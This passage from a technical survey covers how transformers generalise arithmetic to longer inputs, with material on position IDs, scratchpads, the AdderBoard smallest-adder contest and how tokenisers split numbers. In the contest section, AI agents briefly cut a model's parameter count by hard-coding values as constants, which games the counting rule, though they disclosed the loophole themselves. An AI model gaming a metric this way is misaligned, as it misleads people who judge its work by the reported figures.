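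Golowich and colleagues tested this method on parity and variable assignment, not on addition. On chains of two to five assignments, it generalised well to sequences up to three times as long as those in training. An answer counted as correct only if every token and every ID was right. The training data still contained the correct IDs, so the model learned to continue a numbering the designer had invented. For addition, the method could number the answer digits, but the operands would still need IDs supplied from outside the model.

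Lee's scheme, PRISM, goes further and learns relative positions from the tokens alone. At each token, the model keeps a probability for each possible position, and learned gates reset the count or move it up or down. Models trained on 10-digit addition with written-out steps generalised to more than 30 digits without index hints.

The extension ratio is therefore a little above 3, about half that of position coupling, and the steps make the output more than four times as long. Part of this difference may arise because PRISM learns the alignment instead of receiving it, but the models and formats also differ. The designer still has some influence in PRISM, because every step is five tokens long, which makes the movement from one digit to the next regular.

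## Multiplication, many addends, sorting and copying

In a sum of two numbers, each answer digit depends on two operand digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. But in sums of many numbers and in products, each answer digit depends on more digits as the problem grows.

With $m$ addends, each column contains $m$ digits and the carry can be as large as $m-1$. For a product, number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the units upward, starting at 1. The total for column $k$ is then

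$$t_k = c_k + \sum_{i+j=k+1} a_i b_j,$$

where $c_k$ is the carry into the column. In 37 × 925, the hundreds column needs 7 × 9 and 3 × 2, which with a carry of 3 make 72. The 7 also has to meet the 5 in the units column and the 2 in the tens column, so one position ID per digit can't align it with all its partners. Two ten-digit factors have a column with ten such pairs, and two twenty-digit factors have one with twenty.

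Softmax adds a further difficulty because it averages. A head that attends equally to $m$ digits returns their sum divided by $m$, so the network has to multiply by $m$ to recover the sum. Training data with at most ten addends contains no examples that require this for thirty.

### Four addends and an unlearned units digit

Models can have trouble combining digits that they can easily find. *Shattered Compositionality*, which trained small models on sums of four numbers below 1,000, repeated its reversed-answer experiment with rotary positions and with the T5 bias. Both models learned the thousands, hundreds and tens digits, in that order. Neither had learned the units digit after more than two million training steps.

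The test sums came from the same range as the training sums, so this is not a failure of length generalisation. Alignment is also an unlikely cause, because the operands were in ordinary order and each units digit came directly before a plus or equals sign, where an attention head can easily find it.

A more likely cause is that partial progress doesn't improve the model's predictions. If a model reads three of the four units digits, the last digit of the sum is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In the reversed format, the model also writes this digit first, with no other answer digits to help. The leading digit is easier to learn gradually, because a large hundreds digit in any one addend makes a large total more likely. The paper supports this account with a calculation of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Only the highest answer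 digit has any relationship with a single operand digit taken alone. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model learned none of the lower digits.

They also tried scratchpads that grouped the digits by place value, as in 100(8+8+2+3). These changed the course of learning but did not make the models learn from the units digit upward. The models still had to add four digits in one step.

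### Running totals with two levels of IDs

Ordinary position coupling can be enough if the number of addends is fixed, since digits of equal significance can share a position ID across three operands as well as two. In the original position-coupling experiments, three-layer models trained on three addends of up to 40 digits could add three 90-digit numbers.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, let the number of addends vary as well. Their scratchpad consists of running totals, so 57 + 48 + 96 = 201 becomes

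057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The numbers after the equals sign are the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, written with the units digit first. Each total is the previous one plus one addend, so the model only adds two numbers at a time.

It still has to know which two. IDs for place value identify the column but make all the numbers in it look alike, so each token gets a second ID that indicates the number it belongs to:

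| Number as written | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, place value | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
| Level 2, which number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the signs have 1 on the first level. On the second, the sign before each total has the same ID as that total.

To write the last total, the model starts from the third arrow, which has the IDs 1 and 4. It adds one to the first ID and subtracts one from the second, then finds the two digits that both have the resulting IDs, 2 and 3. These are the 6 of 096 and the 5 of 501. They add up to 11, so the model writes 1. This new digit has the IDs 2 and 4, so the next two digits are the 9 and the 0, which make 10 with the carry. The rule is the same in every column and for any number of addends.

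Each level has its own table of learned vectors, and the model adds one vector from each table to the token's embedding. During training, the IDs start at random numbers, as in ordinary coupling.

The training set had 500,000 sums of 2 to 10 addends with 1 to 10 digits each. Half of the sums had addends of equal length, and the rest could mix lengths. The main model had six layers and 63 million parameters. Cho and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sums for every combination of up to 30 addends and up to 30 digits, and counted a response as correct only if the whole scratchpad was right.

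Without the scratchpad, models with NoPE, FIRE or single-level coupling solved sums of the sizes in training and almost nothing larger. The scratchpad helped NoPE and FIRE a little, but models using them could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits and failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. With the scratchpad and two-level coupling, median accuracy was at least 67.8% for every combination of addend count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits.

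Distances in the scratchpad may explain why NoPE and FIRE gained so little. With $m$ addends padded to $w$ digits, the addend's digit for column $k$ is $m(w+1)+2k-1$ tokens before the place where the model uses it. This distance is at most 141 tokens in the training sums, but between 991 and 1,053 for thirty 30-digit numbers. Running totals limit how many digits the model must combine, but they put those digits further apart, a disadvantage that coupled IDs remove.

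An accuracy of 67.8% on the largest sums requires a low error rate per token, because each answer has 1,023 tokens (31 totals of 32 digits, 30 arrows between them and an end marker) and all of them must be correct. If errors were independent, about one token in 2,600 would be wrong. However, these sums fall short of the 95% median that counted as solved in the experiments with two operands, so the extension to three times the training size holds only by a looser standard.

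A smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, did better, with a median of at least 90.0% everywhere on the grid. One layer with four heads also beat the main model, while one layer with two heads handled more addends but failed as soon as the numbers got longer. Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with four heads is enough for operand lengths and counts that both grow exponentially with the size of the vectors. Two heads compute the column sum and the carry, as in two-number addition, and the other two detect when to write an arrow and when to stop.

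Attention patterns in trained models are consistent with this explanation. In a one-layer model with coupled IDs and the scratchpad, each head mostly attended to at most one token in the question and one in the scratchpad. When given eleven addends, a FIRE model without the scratchpad spread its attention over all eleven at every step.

### Products with one short factor

Fixing the length of one factor limits the number of digit pairs in a column. If the second factor has two digits, column $k$ needs only $a_k b_1$, $a_{k-1} b_2$ and the carry. When digits of the same place value in the long factor and the answer share an ID, the digits the model needs from the long factor always have IDs close to that of the current answer digit.

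Position coupling can extend this kind of multiplication without a scratchpad. According to Cho and colleagues, models trained with it on problems whose longer factor had up to 40 digits generalised to 100 digits or more. The models needed at least two layers, and one-layer models failed even on the training lengths. A proof for the two-layer case uses a model with ten heads. Its first layer identifies the two digits of the shorter factor, and its second combines them with several neighbouring digits of the longer one.

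Sabbaghi and colleagues designed a different scheme for their encoders. Relative positions suit the long factor, because shifting it by one place shifts the answer by one place. They don't suit the short factor. Its units digit multiplies every digit of the long factor in the same way, yet its distance from the answer digit changes with every column. Uniform positions therefore give each digit $j$ of the short factor one learned vector, regardless of the position $i$ that attends to it:

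$$\mathbf{p}_{i,j} = \mathbf{c}_j \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The other digits keep their relative positions. Models trained to multiply three-digit numbers by numbers of up to five digits kept 90% of their original accuracy when the longer factor had 16 digits. Models with relative positions alone failed to generalise on this task, and those with absolute positions failed even with a single-digit multiplier. Accuracy fell at 20 digits, where the longer factor filled its padded field.

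As in their addition experiments, the layout has a fixed width, and the researchers used some longer examples to choose a checkpoint. Each digit of the short factor also needs its own vector, so the scheme offers no way to lengthen that factor. Still, the result is stronger than the one Jelassi and colleagues got with relative positions. They reached 35 digits by adding a few products of that length to the training set, so their model had seen the test length.

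### Products of two long factors

When both factors vary, good results within the training lengths are weak evidence of accuracy on longer products. McLeish and colleagues trained looped models on factors of up to 15 digits, using Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's position within its number. The models were almost perfect throughout this range, even on the longest products, where models with FIRE alone struggled. Cho and colleagues point out that the Abacus models' accuracy was close to zero on products beyond the training range.

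By contrast, Cho and colleagues' coupled models without a scratchpad failed to learn even the products within their ten-digit training range, except for some success when one factor was short. They suspect that differences in the attention-layer code explain the discrepancy, and also mention looping and input injection. McLeish and colleagues allowed their multiplication models eight graphics cards for a day, eight times the limit for their addition models. The gap between the two results is therefore poor evidence about position schemes.

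A scratchpad let Cho and colleagues go beyond the training lengths. It has two stages, as in school multiplication, with all its numbers written units first:

37×925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243

The first stage multiplies 37 by the 5, the 2 and the 9, which gives 185, 74 and 333. The second shifts each product one place further left than the one before and adds it to a running total: 185, then 185 + 740 = 925, then 925 + 33,300 = 34,225.

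This takes three levels of IDs. The first connects the digits of 37 with the matching digits of the three partial products. The second connects each digit of 925 with its own partial product and running total. The third gives place value in the final answer, so the IDs encode how far each partial product is shifted. For instance, the 4 in 470 is the units digit of 74 but counts as tens in the answer, so its ID is 2 on the first level and 3 on the third.

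After training on factors of up to 10 digits, models with this scheme multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. With the same scratchpad, NoPE and FIRE correctly computed some products of two 12-digit numbers. The scheme doubles the length of one factor and extends the other by half, well below what coupling achieves on two-number addition. The model also has to write about 870 tokens to reach a 35-digit answer.

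Here the designer uses the position IDs to specify both the columns and which partial result goes with which digit, and uses the scratchpad to set the order of the work. Cho and colleagues concede that these designs rely heavily on intuition.

### Sorting longer numbers and longer lists

Sorting also has two dimensions, the length of the numbers and the length of the list. McLeish and colleagues labelled each number with a letter and asked for the letters in ascending order of the numbers. They reversed the digits, so the list 653, 49, 120 would be written a:356, b:94, c:021, and the answer would be b, c, a. The training lists had up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent for eight-layer models.

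| Test lists | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus and FIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10 numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Up to 30 numbers of up to 10 digits | 21.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
| Both extended to 20 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Both extended to 30 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers and hurt with longer lists, as one would expect from the IDs. The ID of a number's last digit indicates the number's length, and digits with equal IDs are the ones to compare. But every number in the list has the same IDs, so they don't distinguish the twentieth number from the third. Adding FIRE recovers most of what Abacus loses on long lists. A second level of IDs, as in the running totals, might also help, but McLeish and colleagues didn't test one.

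No combination sorted well when both dimensions grew. Looping, which had improved addition, lowered accuracy on the hardest lists from 4.5% to 2.6%. But looped models found the smallest number more often (68.5% against 49.7%), so they may have learned to compare numbers more reliably than to order them.

Answering with letters also means the model does not have to copy the numbers. In *Shattered Compositionality*, small models with absolute positions had to write out four sorted numbers of three or four digits. They typically erred by mixing digits from two numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Such errors were more common when the last digits were in the opposite order to the digits that decided the comparison, as in this pair, than when the two orders agreed (6.63% against 3.61%). The lists were no longer than those in training, so models can make these errors even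 when they do not have to generalise to longer lists.

### Copying without position IDs

Copying a string requires only one earlier token per output token, but the distance to that token grows with the string's length, so an attention head that uses only relative positions has no fixed distance to learn. A constant shift avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues ran their two-layer test, a shift of three places, on a model with rotary positions, and accuracy stayed perfect up to 48 tokens.

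Coupled IDs make ordinary copying just as easy, because each digit and its copy share an ID. In the original position-coupling experiments, one-layer models trained on up to 40 digits could almost perfectly copy and reverse strings of up to 300 digits, the longest length tested.

Hard-ALiBi, the scheme in the scratchpad experiments of Hou and colleagues, achieves long copies without any such labels. It replaces ALiBi's gradual penalty with a cut-off. A head with reach $r$ has the bias

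$$b(\delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \delta < r \\ -\infty & \delta \ge r \end{cases}$$

and so can't see past the last $r$ tokens, counting the current one. In the addition model, six of the sixteen heads had reaches from 1 to 6, and the other ten had no position scheme and could attend anywhere.

The two kinds of head can work together. The short-range heads summarise the last few tokens at every position. An unrestricted head then attends to an earlier position with the same summary and copies the token that came next. The match is by content, using a group of digits instead of a single digit, so it doesn't depend on distance.

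It depends on the groups being distinctive. A random 100-digit number contains, on average, almost five pairs of identical three-digit groups, which would mislead a model that looked only at the last three digits. For six-digit groups, the chance of any repeat is below half a per cent.

### Turing Programs

Reliable copying can support other algorithms. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one cell at a time. Each state of the tape is therefore a copy of the previous state with one small edit. Hou and colleagues call a scratchpad built on this principle a Turing Program. In their addition format, 653 + 49 becomes

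653+49|65d+4j(1,2)|6f+e(1,02)|g+^(0,702)|702

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. In the first step, d and j are the 3 and the 9. Their sum is 12, so the brackets contain the carry, 1, and the result so far, 2. The next step drops the 3 and the 9, marks the 5 and the 4, and updates the brackets. A caret shows that an operand has no digits left.

The models don't need to count columns, because the letters show which digits to add and each step moves them by one place. They mostly copy the remaining digits. In a 100-digit sum, each step has at most about 207 tokens, so the previous step is always within the 500-token window used in training and testing. To reach 98% accuracy at 100 digits after training on up to 50, the models therefore had to copy accurately, many times in a row, over about twice the distance seen in training. They also handled operands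 of unequal length.

Multiplication follows the same plan. For 37 × 925, the first step marks the 7 and writes its product with 925, which is 6475. It keeps the 5 as an answer digit and carries 647. The second step multiplies the 3 by 925, adds the carry to get 3422, keeps the 2 and carries 342. The remaining steps write out the carry. Training on first factors of up to 50 digits gave 97.1% accuracy on 100-digit first factors when the second factor had one digit, and 96.8% when it had three.

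The second factor had the same length in training and testing, and the format depends on that. At each step of the scratchpad, the model multiplies one digit by the entire second factor without intermediate steps, so a longer second factor would mean a longer product to compute at once. Of these methods, only Cho and colleagues' two-stage scratchpad extended both factors, though from a much smaller training range and with lower accuracy.

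In principle, Turing Programs can express any algorithm. Hou and colleagues prove that a short program in a restricted form of RASP, a language for describing transformer operations, can simulate a Turing machine. This holds if no group of $n$ tokens occurs twice and the machine stays within the space of its input. They also trained models on ten randomly generated machines with tapes of up to 50 symbols, and the models predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long. But this test covered only single steps, and one early error can make a complete run fail.

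## Ten-digit addition with as few parameters as possible

In AdderBoard, a public contest that began in early 2026, entrants look for the smallest transformer that can add numbers of a fixed length. Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, first gave two AI coding agents the same prompt, to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then joined in, and by October 2026 the smallest design had five parameters.

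An entry must have at least one self-attention layer and generate its answer token by token. The code that runs it must also work with other weights for another task. The test uses ten edge cases and 10,000 random pairs. In the trained category, a general-purpose algorithm must find the weights from data. In the hand-set category, the designer chooses them, and a working entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, even if training would never find those weights.

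The count includes each distinct value once, however often the model reuses it. It includes learned position encodings but not fixed ones. A learned table for 34 tokens with three entries each would add 102 parameters, more than most of the leading models have in total. Contestants may also choose the input format, provided that it is fixed and does not encode the answer, so they can design the format and the position formula together to align digits without adding parameters.

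### A sinusoid with a period of 11

The 5-parameter design comes from an AI research agent, which produced it in eight minutes from the rules alone. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes the layout. Both operands start with the units digit, and a zero follows each as a separator:

$$a_1 \dots a_{10}\; 0\; b_1 \dots b_{10}\; 0\; s_1 \dots s_{11}$$

Each number and its separator take up 11 tokens. Digit $k$ of the first operand is at position $k$, digit $k$ of the second at $11+k$ and digit $k$ of the answer at $22+k$. A sinusoid that repeats every 11 tokens gives all three digits the same position vector.

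The model predicts answer digit $k$ from the preceding token, whose phase is one step behind. One head attends to the tokens one phase step ahead, $a_k$ and $b_k$. The other attends to tokens at the current phase, which are the previous column's two operand digits and its newly written answer digit. If the sharpness parameter, set to 60, multiplies the cosine of the phase difference, a digit one column off gets less than a ten-thousandth of the attention weight of a digit in the correct column.

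The zeros also act as an eleventh digit of each operand. At the start of the answer, the second head attends only to the two zeros, so there is no carry into the units column. At the eleventh answer digit, the first head attends to the zeros, and the model outputs only the carry.

The model represents each digit as an angle, 36° times its value. For a column sum $t$, candidate digit $j$ scores $\cos(36^\circ (t-j))$, which is highest when $j$ is the last digit of $t$. In 653 + 49, the units digits 3 and 9 sum to 12, which gives 432°. This is the same direction as 72°, so the model outputs 2 without a separate step to drop the ten.

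To detect a carry, the design uses the same test as the two-head construction of Cho and colleagues, subtracting the previous column's answer digit from the sum of its operand digits. The second head's average gives a third of this difference, which is at least 3 if there is a carry and at most 0 otherwise. A smooth on–off gate with a threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases.

The five parameters are the digit angle, the sharpness of attention, the first head's gain, and the gate's threshold and sharpness. This count excludes the number 11, although the model cannot align any columns without it.

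### Rotary positions with a period of 19

On the leaderboard of 16 April 2026, the four smallest hand-set entries had 10, 12, 20 and 27 parameters, and all used rotary positions with a period of 19. The smallest has one head, whose queries and keys have only two entries. Such a head has a single rotating pair, so apart from a constant factor its score for a token $\delta$ places back is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(\delta - c)}{19}\right),$$

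where $c$ is the distance at which it peaks.

The leaderboard lists the period but not the input layout, so the following is a reconstruction. A single head returns one average, so to fetch both digits of a column it should give both the top score. The peaks of this cosine are 19 tokens apart. Ten digits and one separator put matching digits only 11 tokens apart, but replacing that separator with nine filler tokens would make the distance 19. With one separator after the second operand, the two digits would be 10 and 29 tokens back in every column.

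With a period of 11, as in the shorter layout, the answer digit just written is only one eleventh of a turn from the peak. A period of 19 would put it ten nineteenths of a turn away, almost exactly opposite. A head that has to blend the current column with the previous one could then have a broad peak without also attending to that digit. This would suit a one-head model, which has no second head to collect the carry.

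A design can also use a separate head for each digit it reads. Arch222, in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, gives the input layout of a 22-parameter entry: a zero, the reversed first operand, two zeros, the reversed second operand and another zero. Counting tokens in this layout puts the current column's digits 22 and 10 tokens back, and the previous column's digits 23 and 11 tokens back. The model has four heads, which is consistent with one for each of these digits. These distances are also specific to ten-digit numbers.

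Some trained entries seem to use a similar period. The 62-parameter model at the top of the April list has four-entry queries and a rotary base of 3 instead of the usual 10,000. By the usual formula, its slower pair makes a full turn every 10.9 tokens. That would nearly match an 11-token layout of ten digits and one separator, though the leaderboard does not give the designer's reason for choosing 3.

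### Place value from an ALiBi slope of log 10

An ALiBi slope of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ multiplies the softmax term of a token $\delta$ places back by

$$e^{-\delta \ln 10} = 10^{-\delta},$$

so each additional token of distance cuts the weight tenfold. Neighbouring digits of a number differ in value by the same factor.

A 36-parameter entry by the contestant alexlitz uses this. As *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains, the numbers are written in ordinary digit order and padded with zeros, and the start marker, plus sign and equals sign are 11 positions apart. An ALiBi head attends to these markers. The first digit after a marker gets a scale of 0.1, the next 0.01, and so on. The scale restarts after the next marker because the old marker's contribution is by then smaller by a factor of 10¹¹.

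The model multiplies each digit by its place value and adds the results, counting the answer digits it has already written as negative. The total is the part of the answer still to be written. For 653 + 49, the total starts at 702 and falls to 2 after the model writes the 7. The next digit is the largest one that, multiplied by its place value, does not exceed the remainder. Because the model adds the numbers as wholes, it doesn't need to match columns or compute carries.

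Ordinary softmax would not preserve this scale, because it divides by the total. A head attending to only one marker would give it a weight of 1 at any distance. The design uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator, so the weight of a single marker still falls with distance. If the marker's score started at 0, its weight would fall from 1/2 to 1/11 over the first token, a factor of 5.5 instead of 10. Lowering all these scores by 30 makes the denominator almost exactly 1 and the decay almost exactly tenfold per token.

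Storing this kind of total in one activation takes at least 11 reliable decimal digits. 32-bit floats hold about seven, so the model runs in double precision. Its designer doubts that a transformer could learn the method, because the very large output scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains in double precision. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes a related difficulty when short convolutions replace attention. Weights in the proportions 0.01, 0.1 and 1 should allow a model with around ten parameters, but they are hard to learn.

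### The records and how to count them

| Reported | Smallest hand-set | Smallest trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the contest, by late February 2026 | – | 6,080, then 1,644 |
| March 2026 | 36 | 57 |
| Leaderboard of 16 April 2026 | 10 | 62 |
| October 2026 | 5 | – |

The 57-parameter model comes from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) and was not on the April leaderboard. The 5-parameter design, which Ganesan submitted to the leaderboard, got all 10,010 sums right in the contest's own test program with each of three random seeds.

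Small differences between these totals mean little because the totals depend on the counting rule. *TinyAdder*, a collection of versions of the log-10 design, includes one with 95 parameters when all non-zero weights are counted and another with 36 when direct copies are left out. A third version has 9 because it reuses values aggressively, which its own description calls pushing the rules. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 by strict counting and 6 by a disputed count.

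The agents that found the 5-parameter model then lowered its parameter count to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four into the program as constants. They pointed out the loophole themselves, and the count returned to five under a stricter counter. A separate contest partly closes this loophole by also counting frozen parameters and stored numerical tables, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*. That would include a table of sinusoids.

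The record parameter counts for trained models are only upper limits on how many parameters addition needs. Several contestants had found that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, but later models learned the task with less than a tenth of that number. These improvements came from reusing matrices, simplifying them and changing the training data, so the earlier limit must have been due to the methods rather than the task.

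An incomplete algorithm can also pass the 99% threshold. The convolution design processes three columns at a time, and its description gives an expected accuracy of 99.5% because it fails only on long carry chains. That figure appears to be per digit, since counting the possible chains in random ten-digit sums gives about 96% for whole answers. But a window of four columns would get about 99.7% of whole answers right, which is enough to qualify, while still failing on every longer chain. Most of the leading entries got all the test sums right, including edge cases, so this is more a weakness of the threshold than of those models.

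### Adding an eleventh digit

In *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, a discussion thread that ks2048 started on 26 February 2026, a reader asked whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once on eleven-digit numbers. The period-11 design implies that it falls all at once. Eleven digits and a separator take 12 tokens, so the matching digits no longer have the same phase. When the model predicts the units digit of the answer, its first head attends to the hundreds digit of the first operand and the tens digit of the second. The other columns are misaligned too.

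The model can add nine-digit numbers because a zero fills the missing place. Changing the period to 12 would make it correct for eleven digits but wrong for the ten-digit layout. Coupled position IDs avoid this problem because they depend on each digit's place, whatever the length of the number. Arch222 states that the 22-parameter model was deliberately limited to ten digits.

The log-10 design is limited by numerical precision instead. Even with an adjusted layout, its running total would soon lose the units digit, because double precision holds only about 16 decimal digits.

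The period-based entries align digits using the format and a constant that is not counted as a parameter. They therefore show only that the remaining arithmetic needs few parameters at a single length.

### What the smallest trained models had to learn

The 57-parameter model also received its alignment from the designer. Both operands and the answer use the same ten position vectors,

$$\big(3.5\cos(2\pi i/10),\;\; 3.5\sin(2\pi i/10),\;\; 0.15\,i\big),$$

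so digits of equal significance match from the start, as with coupled IDs. An earlier version with 74 parameters had learned the constants in this formula, and its radius of 3.56 and slope of 0.17 came out close to the fixed values that later replaced them. But that version also shared its vectors between the three numbers. Training adjusted the shape of the code without having to find out which digits belong together.

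Carrying was the harder part to learn. Zarechnev first made 30% of the training sums heavy in carries and removed them whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell, the carry-heavy sums returned, and the cycle repeated. Only about one run in ten learned to add. When Zarechnev instead started at 80% and phased these sums out on a fixed schedule, all three runs of the 74-parameter model succeeded. Three runs is a small sample, and Zarechnev names only one successful seed for the 57-parameter model.

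Zarechnev compares the 57 trained parameters with hand-set designs of 36 to 40 and attributes the difference, a factor of about 1.4, to not knowing the solution in advance. The factor rises to 5.7 or 11.4 against the later hand-set records of 10 and 5. This ratio is a poor measure of how hard addition is to learn, because the hand-set count keeps falling as people find new constructions, and the trained and hand-set models use their parameters differently. For instance, the trained model uses five for normalisation weights, which several hand-set designs omit.

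A smaller model is not always harder to train. Sharing one set of weights across the three normalisation steps ruined accuracy when the model's vectors had six entries but worked when they had five, so Zarechnev had to retest each simplification at every size.

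## Arithmetic inside general language models

In ordinary text, a sum can start at any position, its numbers can differ in length, and one token may contain up to three digits, so the offset from an answer digit to the digits it depends on varies. Numbers also begin with the highest digit, which makes place value harder to determine for a model with a causal mask. When a decoder reads 653 one digit at a time, the vector at the 6 can record that this is the first digit but not that it stands for hundreds, because the decoder has not yet reached the 5 and the 3. It can compute the place value only at later tokens, from the length of the number.

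### How tokenisers split a number

GPT-3's tokeniser built its tokens from frequent strings of characters, so 710 might be one token and 711 two, as Singh and Strouse describe in *Tokenization counts* (2024). Later tokenisers are more regular. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. OpenAI's tokenisers split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so any shorter group comes last.

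A six-digit number splits into the same two groups from either end. The trouble starts when it meets a number of another length, such as its own sum. Take 653049 + 512384 = 1165433:

| Grouping | First operand | Second operand | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the left | 653, 049 | 512, 384 | 116, 543, 3 |
| From the right | 653, 049 | 512, 384 | 1, 165, 433 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the last answer token is the sum of the last operand tokens, 049 and 384. If they are grouped from the left instead, the middle answer token, 543, contains the thousands, hundreds and tens digits. The sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer than either number about 60% of the time.

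Singh and Strouse tested how the grouping of digits into tokens affects addition of seven- to nine-digit numbers in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080, made the tokeniser group digits from the right. This raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # or a space, worked about as well. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the gain did not come from having more tokens to compute with.

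Most of GPT-3.5's errors came from sums longer than both operands, where its accuracy with left-hand grouping was 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, was wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the operands, the model got about 94% right. In most of those problems the operands had different lengths, so their groups did not match each other either. GPT-3.5 could evidently realign two operands, but it usually failed when the answer's groups matched neither.

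The effect persisted in 2025. In tests by Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which split into full three-digit groups. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the operands, they most often shifted them by three places, the length of a full token. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens, typically shifted them by one place.

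### Single digits or groups of three

Grouping digits leaves fewer tokens to align but makes each column harder to add. Three-digit tokens raise the number of possible inputs to a column from 200 to two million. The model also has to learn which digits each token contains. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model adding numbers from 10 to 99 reached 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner with digit tokens than with one token per number.

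Position does not explain most of this advantage. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small decoders on three-digit addition and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. Most of the effect came from the answer's tokens, because single-digit tokens require the model to predict each digit separately. On longer numbers, of up to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues found more misalignment in models with single-digit tokens, as one would expect if three times as many tokens are harder to keep aligned.

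At least one large open model, the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, uses the compromise of grouping digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites the results of Singh and Strouse as the reason. Each three-digit token then always covers whole thousands or whole units, and the length of the first group gives a hint about the length of the number. The model still has to find the matching group, and it has to determine how many digits the answer has before writing the first token.

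### Position schemes in recent models

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues note in *LeRoPE* (2026) that rotary positions (RoPE) are the standard choice in current language models. More recent designs often keep them in only some layers. Trinity Large repeats a block of three local layers and one global layer. The local layers use RoPE and attend only to a window of recent tokens, while the global layer attends to the whole text and has no position scheme. Kimi K3 also has global layers without positions, but alternates them with a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens.

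Three small models whose designs Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, summarises show how much the combinations vary:

| Model | Digits per token | Layers and positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.2 3B | one to three | RoPE attention throughout |
| Gemma 4 E4B | one | attention with two RoPE settings |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | one | 24 linear-attention layers, 8 attention layers |
| Trinity Large | one to three, grouped from the right | RoPE in local layers, no positions in global layers |

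Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how a global layer without positions can still tell near tokens from far ones. Suppose a local head averages the last $w$ tokens. Its outputs at two positions $d$ tokens apart share $w-d$ of those tokens, so their similarity is roughly

$$c(d) \approx 1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad\text{for } d < w,$$

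and zero beyond that. The global layer can use this similarity to favour recent tokens. Unlike the position signal in a model that has only global layers, this one does not fade as the text gets longer.

For digits, however, the signal is coarse. With a window of 128 tokens, the similarity is 0.992 one token away and 0.984 two tokens away. Like ALiBi's bias, the similarity falls steadily with distance, so by itself it can't single out a digit 20 tokens back. A mixed model could instead use RoPE in its local layers to count digits from the start of a number, and its global layer could then match digits by that count, much as a model does with index hints. Dawes and colleagues tested language modelling, not arithmetic, so this remains a possibility.

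General models have adopted RoPE but not FIRE, the learned bias that did best with index hints. Schröder and colleagues know of no use of FIRE or KERPLE outside research, and suggest that the extra computation is one reason. RoPE rotates each query and key once and leaves the rest of the attention calculation unchanged. FIRE needs a value for every pair of tokens, or about 34 million values for a text of 8,192 tokens. When the query's position is past FIRE's threshold, the value depends on that position as well as the distance between the tokens, so the model can't look it up by distance alone. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, adds that pairwise schemes are harder to fit into optimised attention code.

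Developers also choose a scheme for its effect on all text, and long sums are a tiny part of that. Karypis and colleagues let the model learn its rotation speeds, and found that ordinary RoPE needed 3.4% more computation to match the result. One pair of entries came to dominate the position signal, making a full turn about every 2.2 training lengths. At a training length of 2,048 tokens, that is 0.08° per token, far too slow to separate neighbouring digits. Learning the speeds improved text prediction, but this gives no reason to expect better digit alignment.

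### Addition within dialogue

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on plain sums carries over to sums in a conversation. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues contained many sums with two or three digits but few with four or five. The longer examples came from plain sums, which are easy to generate.

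The experiment compared learned absolute positions, no position encoding, and random tags. A random tag is a random vector attached to each token, which distinguishes two identical digits without indicating their order. The table gives the percentage accuracy on five-digit sums after 100 passes through the data. "Spaced sums" have random spaces between the characters.

| Scheme | In dialogue, trained on dialogues only | In dialogue, plain sums added | In dialogue, spaced sums added | As plain sums, plain sums added |
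| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned absolute | 13 | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| No positions | 11 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
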